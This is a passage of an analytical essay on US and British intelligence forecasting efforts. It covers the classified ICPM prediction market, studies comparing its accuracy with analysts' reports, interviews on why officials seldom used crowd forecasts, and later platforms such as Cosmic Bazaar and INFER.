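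IARPA plausibly learned to avoid cash from what happened to PAM in 2003, but this is an inference. Neither Matheny's slides nor the program description in the June call mentions PAM. IARPA also had other reasons to avoid cash, since it was developing methods for intelligence analysts, who could hardly accept bonuses for correctly predicting a war.

The research label probably helped as well. IARPA wrote about study participants, error rates and ethics review boards, and FCW's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010) presented the program as a search for better software. IARPA could also point to its targets when asked what the money was buying, while DARPA had no such answer ready for FutureMAP.

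IARPA also kept control of the questions. Traders in PAM could have proposed their own, and its public website displayed invented prices for an assassination. In ACE the program manager approved every question, and the June call required the teams to keep questions and forecasts behind a password, so outsiders would have seen less that could shock them. But the contest was not really secret, since thousands of volunteers could see the questions and press coverage brought in more recruits.

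These protections operated together and no senator ever tested them, so their separate effects cannot be measured. ACE also started seven years after PAM, at an agency without John Poindexter or a surveillance program Congress wanted to close. A contest with cash prizes might have survived in those conditions, though it would have been much harder to defend.

The fixed schedule also helped. IARPA had planned ACE to last about four years, so it never had to persuade Congress or an intelligence agency to support forecasting permanently. It could end the program in 2015 and call it a success, even though no operating office had committed to using the methods.

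## How the classified market ran for ten years and lost its sponsor

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) opened in 2010 as a market inside government, which the designers of the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) had decided against. It used points, which avoided the legal problems that had worried them, but it ran into their other obstacle, which was that no single agency was interested enough to keep it permanently. Its funding ran out in 2020.

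### Trading on a classified network

According to Samotin and colleagues, IARPA launched the market with the Director of National Intelligence's office for Analytic Integrity and Standards, which monitors the quality of analysts' work. Ciocca and colleagues describe the market as voluntary and open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearances. A company called Inkling may have supplied the software. Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) reports that IARPA officials contacted the company early on and that its clients included several unnamed intelligence agencies.

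Traders used their points to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions about world events. Most questions stayed open for several months to a year. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give an invented example of a typical question, about whether two armed groups in a certain country will have a lethal confrontation by a certain date. A confrontation counts as lethal if it kills at least 100 of the groups' members within a week, including at least 10 on each side.

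The market's administrators usually settled questions using reports by the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, or at least two independent reports of other kinds. Many of the outcomes were therefore public news, although the trading was secret. The administrators could void a question if its outcome stayed unclear.

The commonly cited count of 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people comes from a January 2018 presentation. The market ran for about two more years, so the final totals were probably higher. The 2018 figures average about 44 forecasts per member over up to eight years, but participation was uneven. Stastny and Lehner report that several hundred people traded often and regularly, which is perhaps a tenth of the membership. One person told Samotin and colleagues that many analysts took part because they enjoyed it.

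Traders chose their own questions. An expert on the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the ruble, so the market price on a question did not necessarily reflect the views of the government's specialists on that question.

### Comparing the market with analysts' reports

Comparisons between forecasts and finished intelligence are rare. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence agencies resist scientific measurement of accuracy and would rather judge analysis by critical review. Such measurement is also hard, because the reports usually express probability in words. It isn't obvious, for example, how to score a report that expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of violence.

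Stastny and Lehner dealt with this by having experienced analysts read the reports and state the probabilities they seemed to imply. Their study used 41 highly regarded reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner turned forecasts in the text into questions and had the office that produced each report review the wording. They dropped six questions, leaving 99, of which 71 had precise criteria and 28 kept the reports' vaguer language.

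The administrators posted the questions on the market while five readers who had not written the reports answered the same questions. For each question, a reader first wrote down her own probability. She then read the whole report and gave the probability she thought it implied, regardless of her own view. Next she adjusted that figure for events since the report came out, and finally she updated her own forecast. Each question had between one and four readers, and the researchers compared their answers with the market price on the same day.

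Error here is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% has an error of 0.30 if the event happens and 0.70 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.371 |
| Probability implied by the report, adjusted for later events | 0.394 |
| Probability implied by the report | 0.416 |

The market was therefore about 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the reports, and it was more accurate on both the precise and the vague questions.

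The traders' newer information seems to explain only part of the market's lead. A report's questions reached the market 13 to 237 days after the report, but the lead shrank with longer delays, when it should have grown if newer information were the cause. When the readers took later events into account, they closed only about a fifth of the gap.

Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Only four of the 35 events that the market priced at 20% to 40% happened, and only four of the 15 that it priced at 60% to 80%. The reports exaggerated the chance of events even more. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard.

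The reports still helped readers in a way these scores don't measure. Readers moved their own forecasts in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion 37 times, and became more accurate in 32 of those cases. They had apparently learned from the reports' analysis of causes while rejecting their forecasts.

### Mandel's objections and the reply

David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defense research agency, doubted that the readers had measured the reports at all. In *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019), he argues that people who have just written down their own forecasts can't simply set them aside when they interpret a report. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports. The readers who forecast well also attributed accurate probabilities to the reports. In his view, the study had compared the market with five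 analysts outside it rather than with the reports.

Mandel then compared the readers' own forecasts with the market and found no significant difference in their Brier scores. This weakens the case for crediting the market's success to the wisdom of crowds, because each reader had worked alone. By the simpler measure in the table, though, the market was about seven points ahead of the readers' first forecasts. The Brier score penalizes large misses more heavily, so the market may have made bolder forecasts than the readers and sometimes been badly wrong.

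The reports themselves did poorly. Their Brier score, as the readers interpreted them, was 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Either the reports' forecasts were nearly useless on these questions, or readers lost much of the forecasts' meaning when they turned words into numbers. That loss probably explains a good part of the poor score, because on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

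Mandel also pointed out that the traders had several advantages besides the market itself. They chose which questions to answer and when, and they learned how their forecasts turned out. People who disliked numbers could choose not to take part. Analysts who write intelligence reports usually can't choose their subject or deadline, and they have more to lose if they are wrong.

Lehner and Stastny (2023), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that a correlation alone doesn't prove bias. Suppose someone forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather website's forecasts. The two sets will be highly correlated because both are higher in summer, even though her own forecasts had no effect on what she copied.

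To separate bias from this kind of agreement, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced her. That correlation averaged 0.26, while the correlation with her own forecasts averaged 0.43. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation the two sets of forecasts have in common, about 7% and 18%. The difference is roughly the 12% that Lehner and Stastny attribute to bias. That bias is real but much smaller than Mandel had suggested.

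Lehner and Stastny also rejected the idea that each report contained one correct probability for readers to find. The report writers may have meant nothing more exact than "fair chance", and the study measured the reports as readers understood them. This is a good practical answer, since officials also have to interpret the words. But Lehner and Stastny did not explain why analysts working alone had done about as well as the market by the Brier score.

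The study therefore supports a limited conclusion, that on these questions an official who wanted a probability would have done better to look at the market than to infer one from a report. It doesn't show that the traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports, because nobody asked those people for probabilities. It also doesn't show that the market's advantage came from combining many people's views. Lehner was working at IARPA, the market's sponsor, when the study appeared. Samotin and colleagues say without qualification that the market was more accurate than traditional reports, which goes further than this evidence allows. They cite the 2018 study but not Mandel's critique.

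Mandel proposed a cleaner test in which analysts would answer the same questions as the market, some using the agencies' seven approved phrases for probability and others using numbers. The market lost its funding the year after he published the proposal.

### The search for an owner

A research agency can build a forecasting market, but another organization normally has to take over running it. IARPA says its programs last three to five years, involve partners from the intelligence agencies throughout, and then hand over what they have developed. The ICPM ran for ten years, at least twice as long as such a program should, because it had become a service with regular users but still depended on a research sponsor.

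The handover needed a transition partner, an operating office that would run the market and bring its forecasts into intelligence analysis. The National Intelligence Council took on the role first. It was a natural choice because it produces the agencies' joint estimates and could have put the market's forecasts next to the analysts' own. But the council later handed the market back to IARPA. Samotin and colleagues don't say when or why, but their interviews suggest several possible reasons, such as officials' lack of interest in numerical forecasts.

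IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system was outside their mission of researching and developing new methods. *Dr. Seth Goldstein*, a biography from September 2019, lists the market last among his projects as an IARPA program manager. He also ran a research contest on combining human and machine forecasts, two public prize competitions and a program on learning lessons from the past. The biography says he "co-manages" the market, so someone else, perhaps in another office, shared the work. The market's funding ran out within about a year.

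Most of this account comes from one anonymous source, whom Samotin and colleagues cite for IARPA's reasoning. They conducted their interviews between June 2021 and May 2022, when memories were fairly fresh, but someone at the council might describe the handover differently. The explanation is plausible because it fits IARPA's published description of its role, but it also favors IARPA by placing responsibility on the offices that declined to take over the market.

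In their 2022 table, Ciocca and colleagues listed the market's shutdown year as "N/A", the same entry they gave a CIA-sponsored project that was still running. But they evidently knew that the National Intelligence Council's earlier attempt was over, because they also wrote that the council would "once again be piloting" a forecasting platform. The council had announced the new platform in the fall of 2021, about a year after the ICPM's funding expired. Its leaders had therefore not rejected crowd forecasting for good, but they returned to it too late to save a market that already had thousands of members.

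### What secrecy and points cost

Using points instead of money protected the market, as it did ACE, from the charge that people could profit from killings. It also removed most of the incentive to leak or trade on inside knowledge, because a trader who knew about a coming raid could gain only a higher ranking.

Secrecy also protected the market. It had no public website from which a senator could read out examples, and foreign governments couldn't watch its prices or easily manipulate them. Mandel notes that the ICPM closely resembled Looney's 2004 proposal, made in response to the PAM affair. The design succeeded in avoiding a second scandal, although the market, like ACE, also started in easier conditions than PAM.

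Classifying the market most directly limited how many people could take part. A few hundred regular traders, far fewer people than IARPA's public contest recruited, had to cover questions about the whole world without help from outsiders. Samotin and colleagues asked whether future platforms should be classified. Of the 18 people who gave an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted one of each kind, and three wanted only a classified one. All the interviewees favored including foreign allies, though one thought this would probably work only on an unclassified system. Most interviewees already had some connection to forecasting, so other officials may be more cautious about leaks.

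Secrecy also made it hard for the ICPM to build a public reputation. The Good Judgment Project could publish its questions, its scores and a series of papers, and Philip Tetlock co-wrote a popular book about it. Stastny and Lehner had to illustrate their study of the ICPM with fictional countries, and they used only five readers because few people were allowed to see the reports. When the ICPM needed money, its supporters could point to little public evidence that it worked. Outside researchers, journalists and members of the public who might have defended it had never been able to use it.

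More publicity may not have saved the market. Several people told Samotin and colleagues that a forecasting program needs a senior official who wants its results, and a classified market can find one without publicity. The public contest got far more attention and beat the ICPM on accuracy, yet no operating office adopted its polling methods for finished intelligence either. Secrecy probably left the market with fewer defenders, but the more immediate problem was that no office with a budget needed its forecasts enough to pay for them.

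## Why analysts and officials seldom used the forecasts

One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that analysts cited the ICPM in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its ten years. ACE's polling methods had even less effect. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course to analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put poll results into finished intelligence.

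The figure is one person's estimate, and it may understate the market's influence. An analyst could check the price and rethink a judgment without ever mentioning it, and an office deciding whether to pay for the market could not count uses it didn't see. The same interviewee said analysts might have found the market easier to use in reports if its output had been easier to cite under the agencies' documentation rules.

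### The 2022 interviews

Samotin and colleagues studied why the agencies made little use of forecasts that often seemed more accurate than their own. They held 25 half-hour interviews with people who had produced or received intelligence analysis. The interviewees had spent a median of 12 years in government, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser.

The researchers drew five possible explanations from earlier work on bureaucracies, new technology and the communication of risk.

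| Explanation | Interviewees | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 of 25 (60%) | Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Officials did not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and officials did not know how good the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | The platforms took too much time or effort |
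| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People did not understand where the numbers came from |

To get these figures, the researchers asked interviewees how new forecasting initiatives could get past the research stage and become permanent. They inferred the barriers from the answers and from relevant remarks elsewhere in the interview. Each of the three researchers classified every interview separately. An answer counted toward an explanation if any of them saw a connection, although, according to a note, they discussed their disagreements until they all agreed. The average interview counted toward 1.8 explanations.

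The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is too large to be due to classification errors. The order of the top three means little because the difference between 60% and 48% is only three people.

### Analysts' careers

Analysts had little to gain by citing the market. One interviewee said that the agencies keep analysts focused on specific tasks, which discourages them from trying new techniques. Another said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," and two others pointed out that no agency has the job of introducing analytic tools across all the rest.

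The market also threatened analysts who had built careers on a reputation for expertise, because rank carried no weight in it. One interviewee speculated that mid-level officials would be wary of numerical forecasts because these would create a record of where the officials had been wrong.

Citing a forecast could leave a record of an analyst's mistake. Suppose she writes that a coup is unlikely, and it happens. She can say that "unlikely" did not mean impossible. But if she also mentioned that the price on a prediction market implied a 60% chance, her managers can see that she had a better forecast and rejected it.

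Philip Tetlock described the same incentive at a conference in June 2026. He said that when high-status experts give explicit numbers, "the best they can do is tie", and more often they risk losing status (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026).

The official rules already discourage this kind of caution. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also requires agencies to review their reports against its standards, but not to score forecasts against what happened, so analysts risk little in the review by staying vague.

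### Officials' interest and the search for a champion

Many interviewees thought that the officials who receive intelligence had little use for the numbers. One said that policymakers would mean to read the forecasts but rarely do so. Another thought that the tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Similar complaints date back to the early 1970s, when Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, conceded that the agencies had failed to acknowledge uncertainty but added that "consumers seldom show gratitude" for such acknowledgments, as Marchio (2014) recounts in *The Intelligence Community's Struggle to Express Analytic Uncertainty in the 1970s*.

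Yet most of the interviewees wanted percentages for themselves. Ciocca and colleagues, whose report appears to draw on the same interviews, put explicit percentages first among the features policymakers wanted. One policymaker asked for figures rounded to the nearest 5% to avoid overstating their precision. So people who liked numbers were reporting that other officials didn't. They may have been right, because people who agree to an interview about forecasting probably like probabilities more than most of their colleagues do.

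Most of those who raised the problem wanted a champion, a senior official who would ask for the forecasts and preferably controlled a budget. They did not think the whole government had to change its habits. If an undersecretary wanted to see the crowd's estimate in every report, analysts would supply it. One interviewee suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same exposure for their work. Another thought a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

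The argument is plausible, and it would explain why career incentives and official indifference came up together so often. But Samotin and colleagues describe no case in which a champion ensured that a forecasting program survived. The argument is also hard to refute, since anyone can say that a cancelled program lacked a strong enough champion.

Officials who champion forecasting programs also leave their jobs. Ten interviewees said a forecasting program should sit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight named the National Intelligence Council. In May 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the council's acting chair and his deputy, according to Just Security's *Trump Administration Politicized Intelligence*. Gabbard resigned a year later. Her acting successor announced a further staff cut of about 30%, though *Estimating the estimators* notes that the New York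 Times doubted the cuts had gone that far. An official who had adopted a forecasting platform in either office could easily have been gone before the platform had a useful record.

### Doubts about accuracy and method

Nearly half the interviewees thought people would have used the forecasts more if they had known more about their value. One former analyst admitted he had assumed the traders were bored colleagues without real jobs. Another interviewee thought the agencies had tried the methods too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting* made them well known.

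Samotin and colleagues are a little unfair to the doubters in treating this as ignorance of a proven tool. The main published comparison between the market and finished intelligence did not appear until 2018, and David Mandel disputed it a year later. Mandel also points out that traditional reports usually combine several people's opinions, because colleagues and managers review them. An analyst might reasonably have thought that this review already provided much of the benefit of a crowd.

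The low figure for transparency probably understates how much people cared about where the forecasts came from. Few mentioned it when asked how to make a program permanent, but when the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how the platform worked, who had taken part or what evidence lay behind the number. One person said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning, but the researchers discuss that remark under lack of interest.

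### How far to trust the interviews

The main interview question probably inflated the score for bureaucratic politics, because it opened with the statement that earlier efforts had been shut down "mostly for bureaucratic reasons". Ciocca and colleagues print the whole question, but Samotin and colleagues quote only its second half.

It also asked for remedies, and a remedy doesn't always reveal a cause. Someone who recommends finding a champion may believe that officials were uninterested, that no office had the money, or just that every government program needs a senior supporter. The researchers' summary lists this recommendation under lack of interest, but it would fit equally well under bureaucratic politics.

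The researchers approached people they knew through forecasting projects or academic work, and some of those people suggested colleagues. Of the 22 people whom Ciocca and colleagues name, eight were fellows at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania center that published their report. Its director, Michael Horowitz, co-wrote both papers. The interviewees were optimistic, giving on average a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

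Samotin and colleagues concede that their sample may favor crowdsourcing, but they see no clear way for this to bias interviewees' views on why the agencies neglected it. One obvious way is that people who like a tool are inclined to blame the offices that ignored it before they blame the tool. Samotin and colleagues also seem to have interviewed few of the analysts who saw the market and decided against using it, though those analysts' reasons matter most. They suggest that the agencies could run a larger, classified survey, which would be the best way to reach these analysts.

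The study is still the best evidence on the subject, and its broad finding is credible because it fits the way the ICPM lost its sponsor. But the interviews record what informed people believed, so they can't show how many more analysts would have cited the market if any one barrier had been removed.

### Were officials right to ignore the numbers?

Officials may also have ignored the forecasts because they had no use for them. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening.

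An example shows when she would be right. Suppose an aid agency can move supplies to a border now for $2 million. If refugees arrive and the supplies aren't there, an emergency airlift will cost $20 million. Moving the supplies early saves money on average if the chance of a refugee crisis is above 10%, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million. An official should therefore send them whether the forecast is 20% or 40%, and a more accurate forecast within that range wouldn't change the decision.

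Now suppose that moving the supplies costs $6 million, which raises the threshold to 30%. If the true chance is 40% but the official is told 20%, she waits and faces an expected cost of $8 million instead of paying $6 million, so the same error now costs $2 million on average. A forecast is valuable when it could move someone's estimate across a threshold, and the organizers of a research contest have no particular reason to ask about such cases.

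The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, argues that IARPA's forecasting tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions that were relevant to policy. That choice made sense for research, because IARPA needed many questions with clear answers to measure accuracy. But it seems to have made it harder to persuade officials with decisions to make that the results were useful.

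This explanation is weaker for the ICPM, because the market's questions in the 2018 comparison came from intelligence reports. If the market's forecasts were irrelevant to officials, so were the forecasts that the agencies' analysts had chosen to make. Officials may well have read the reports for their explanations of events and paid little attention to the forecasts. That would justify ignoring a market price that came without an explanation, but it would also mean that the agencies were producing many forecasts that nobody needed.

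Officials were probably right to ignore most of the forecasts but should have had a way to request the few that could have helped them.

### Requiring analysts to cite the crowd

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. One thought this would keep analysis from being "politicized and cherry-picked" on its way up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to meet the requirement without giving the forecasts much thought, or to resent it enough to turn against the platform.

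The researchers asked about mentioning forecasts and explaining disagreements in a single question, so the 60% figure doesn't separate support for the two. Ciocca and colleagues report that nearly everyone wanted analysts to explain a disagreement with the crowd, but that many worried about a rigid rule requiring forecasts in every report. A rule could satisfy both groups by requiring analysts to discuss the crowd's estimate only when it differed from their own by at least, say, 20 percentage points. Analysts would write fewer empty citations, and officials would learn about the cases where either the analysts or the crowd were likely to be badly wrong.

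Directive 203 is a precedent for change by mandate, but the change was slow. After the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The National Intelligence University traces the first version of the directive, in 2007, to that law. The version that tied words to ranges of probability followed in 2015, eleven years after the law passed.

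In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The writer also says that analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the directive's list, so the complaint must be that they used the words without thinking about the directive's probability ranges. Analysts could also fail to follow a rule on crowd forecasts.

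### The words for probability

The directive gives analysts two sets of words to choose from.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

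Ciocca and colleagues consider these ranges too wide. Suppose an analyst thinks a ceasefire has an 80% chance and writes "likely", and an official reads the word as 55%. If the analyst is right about the chance, the official's expected Brier score is 0.22, compared with 0.16 for the analyst. The official would have scored 0.25 by ignoring the report and guessing 50%, so misreading the word removes most of the improvement that the analyst's estimate offered over a guess.

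The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wants four broader categories instead, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. But the directive requires that precision only in its two extreme categories. Samotin and colleagues cite research showing that even the difference between 30% and 35% carries reliable information in crowd forecasts. Broader categories might be easier for analysts to use, but they would lose more of that information.

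Wide ranges would also defeat a rule on explaining disagreements. A market price of 56% and an analyst's private estimate of 79% both count as "likely", so a reader would see no disagreement to explain. The rule would work only if analysts wrote down a number, which many reportedly fear doing.

### Better questions and reasons

Several interviewees wanted the questions to come from decision-makers, for example through the National Security Council's requests to the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' memo also proposes that officials help write them. This is the most direct answer to the complaint of irrelevance, but it would take up busy officials' time, and the questions they care about are often hard to resolve. For example, "Will sanctions work?" needs a lot of editing before anyone can score it.

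A combined forecast can be hard to explain because forecasters may give the same probability for different reasons. Two forecasters might both put the chance of a coup at 30%, one because she thinks the army is loyal and the other because he thinks it is too divided to act. A platform can collect short explanations and show officials the main ones on each side. These would also give analysts more than a market price to work with in meeting Directive 203, which requires them to describe their sources and methods and explain why they are uncertain.

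*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, combines both ideas. In a summary of the paper, a co-author concedes that narrow forecasting questions are "not that useful in isolation". The method is to start with scenarios of how an issue might develop, then identify the forces behind each one and the early signs that it is coming true. The next step is to turn those signs into forecasting questions and keep the ones whose answers would be most informative. As the forecasts change, staff revise the scenarios and brief officials on them.

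### Fitting forecasts into existing methods

The most recent case for working within the agencies' habits is RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026). It presents forecasting as a supporting discipline for the structured techniques that analysts already use, such as red teaming, in which a team argues from the adversary's point of view. For instance, an analyst could ask a red team how a government might respond to sanctions and then have a crowd estimate the chance of each response.

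This approach tactfully presents forecasting as a way to strengthen analysts' work rather than replace it, which should reassure those worried about their status. Samotin and colleagues had already called crowdsourcing a complement to traditional analysis in 2022, so the newer part of the proposal is its attention to particular techniques.

The evidence for the techniques is weak, however. An earlier RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies strongly promoted the techniques but had made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. In a small sample, reports that used them considered a broader range of outcomes, which is desirable but does not show that the reports were more accurate. The agencies could test a technique's effect on accuracy by asking some analysts to use it and others to work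 without it, then comparing the Brier scores of their forecasts.

Such a test would need the record of scored forecasts that some analysts are said to fear, and an office willing to pay for it. RAND's own forecasting platform closed within about three months of the paper's publication.

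## The later forecasting platforms in Britain and the United States

In April 2021 no American intelligence agency was running a forecasting tournament, according to The Economist, though some tournaments continued in the Pentagon and elsewhere. By then the British government had opened Cosmic Bazaar, partly modelled on ACE, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was running Foretell. Both platforms were prediction polls and used software from Cultivate Labs.

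### Cosmic Bazaar

Cosmic Bazaar does not seem to have had the ICPM's trouble finding an owner. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment apparently ran it from the start. The government created the office after Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, according to the office's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. The office also sets out how British analysts should train, so a tool for improving analysis fitted its job.

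Participants could use only public information, so the site was unclassified and officials could log in from home or abroad. They chose among 30 to 40 open questions. The site ranked forecasters by accuracy, and the only rewards were virtual badges and branded notebooks. Forecasters were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could challenge an ambassador's reasoning without worrying about rank. They could vote for one another's comments, and experts gave seminars to help them with the questions.

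By April 2021, a year after the launch, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Only about 200 of them forecast regularly. The total had reached 19,000 by November 2021, according to Ciocca and colleagues, so the pace had risen from roughly 830 forecasts a month in the first year to about 1,300 a month. In February 2023, INFER reported 2,000 forecasters and again 41 departments, though the department figure may have been repeated from The Economist and not newly counted.

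The best public example of the site's usefulness came in October 2020, when forecasters' answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity there was greater than officials had thought. Others in government then looked at the country more closely, and the warning proved right. The Economist also reported that the site's findings were "trickling into" policy teams working on covid and counter-terrorism.

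Officials picked the Mozambique example after they knew the outcome, and they would have had less reason to tell a journalist about any false alarms the site raised that autumn. Charlie Edwards, who trained British analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so forecasters were "incredibly accurate", but the article gives no scores. The training framework names him as the director of the office that ran the site, so he was not a neutral judge.

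Ciocca and colleagues proposed Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, citing the number of participants and the range of departments they came from. They inferred that such a varied crowd was probably more accurate, although the government had released no information about who the users were. ACE gives some reason to expect a crowd of this kind to forecast well, but Cosmic Bazaar's reputation is based on participation, and the British government does not appear to have published a Brier score for the site or compared its forecasts with analysts' reports.

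It is also unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar still exists. The latest public signs of activity date from 2023. The lack of news since then is weak evidence either way, because the ICPM also ended without an announcement.

In 2023, Cosmic Bazaar and INFER asked some identical questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters were mostly British officials, while INFER was open to the public, so comparing their scores could have supplied some of the missing evidence on whether working in government helped people forecast these subjects. INFER's review of the year, *Looking back* (2023), says that the organizers "gained comparative insight from the two communities" but gives no scores.

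In a second comparison that year, INFER put several questions about AI, the media and misinformation to both its own forecasters and people attending a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials. The two groups differed strikingly about the immediate risks of AI, but the review doesn't report which group was closer to the truth.

### Foretell and INFER

Jason Matheny, who had managed ACE and then led IARPA, founded CSET in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker. CSET describes Foretell as a pilot project that connected forecasts of near-term events with the larger questions policymakers cared about. It doesn't say who paid for the pilot, but the money probably came from Open Philanthropy as well.

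In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, which the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran with Cultivate Labs. The laboratory's chief scientist, Adam Russell, led the project. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* describes INFER's two goals as giving federal agencies forecasts about American competitiveness in technology, especially AI, and studying how to get good answers from people with little training in a subject.

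INFER was open to anyone but also paid selected forecasters. It started 2022 with 100 "Pro Forecasters", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog*, and they could earn a few hundred dollars a month. If each had earned $300 a month, the total would have been $360,000 a year. ACE's winning team had paid people at most $250 a season for their time.

INFER was more open about its mistakes than Cosmic Bazaar. In August 2022 it published a post about why its crowd of forecasters had given only a 30% chance to a monkeypox outcome that then happened.

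The National Intelligence Council's role in INFER is unclear. INFER was apparently the platform that the council had announced in the fall of 2021, because Ciocca and colleagues list the council as the agency behind it. But when RAND later described the program's origins, it named only one funder, Open Philanthropy, which had provided "seed funding". The council may have contributed money as well as its name, but there is no public account of it doing so.

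Open Philanthropy also paid for the report in which Ciocca and colleagues called INFER the "future of American forecasting". They disclosed the grant, and nothing suggests that the funder shaped their conclusions. But the same private donor supported both the platform and the most prominent recommendation that the government adopt such platforms, so neither is good evidence that the agencies themselves wanted one.

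INFER was supposed to include three platforms. The public site was the first, and Ciocca and colleagues expected two more later in 2022, for people in the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In February 2024 RAND still described classified government sites as a future goal. After RAND took over, INFER referred on a web page to an "ecosystem of forecasting platforms" but did not name a second one. The two government platforms probably never opened, at least in INFER's first two years, although an agency could have opened a site on a classified network without announcing it.

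With only the public site, INFER would have been in a weak position, because it had to send its forecasts to officials from outside. Analysts would have used the government sites at work, and an agency that came to rely on them would have had a reason to pay for the program after the seed money ran out.

In 2023 INFER held workshops on Iran's nuclear capabilities and its influence over armed groups in the region, with experts from inside and outside the intelligence and defense agencies. It then sent analysts regular reports on the forecasts, in which a large language model summarized the forecasters' reasoning. These summaries gave officials the explanations that the ICPM's prices had lacked. INFER's review does not mention any decision that the reports changed.

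### Breaking a large question into small ones

The questions that interest officials most, such as "What does Russia want?" or "Will China become more aggressive?", are often too vague to score. Philip Tetlock calls this problem the "rigour-relevance trade-off", and Foretell and its successors were largely an attempt to get around it.

They divided large questions into smaller ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the steps. Staff identify the forces behind a strategic question, which they call drivers, and look for events or statistics that would show where each driver is heading. Staff then write forecasting questions about these. CSET had tried this at Foretell with the question "What is the future of the DOD-Silicon Valley relationship?"

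In March 2022 INFER applied the method to the question of whether the United States would keep its competitive advantage in AI. It took six drivers from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. One was microelectronics, where the commission wanted the country to regain a lead of two generations. Two days after a post explaining that driver, INFER released a question about ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

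| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic question | Will the United States retain its competitive advantage in AI? |
| Drivers | Strategy, talent, innovation, protection of intellectual property and technology, microelectronics, associated technologies |
| Forecasting question, under microelectronics | What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States in 2022? |
| Crowd's final forecast | Less than 5%: 7%; from 5% to under 10%: 83%; 10% to 15%: 10%; more than 15%: 1% |
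| Outcome | From 5% to under 10% |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived question page, *What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States* (2022), records 332 forecasts by 62 people. For questions with more than two possible answers, the Brier score adds the squared differences between each answer's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The crowd's final forecast scored 0.17² + 0.07² + 0.10² + 0.01², or about 0.04. Giving each answer 25% would have scored 0.75.

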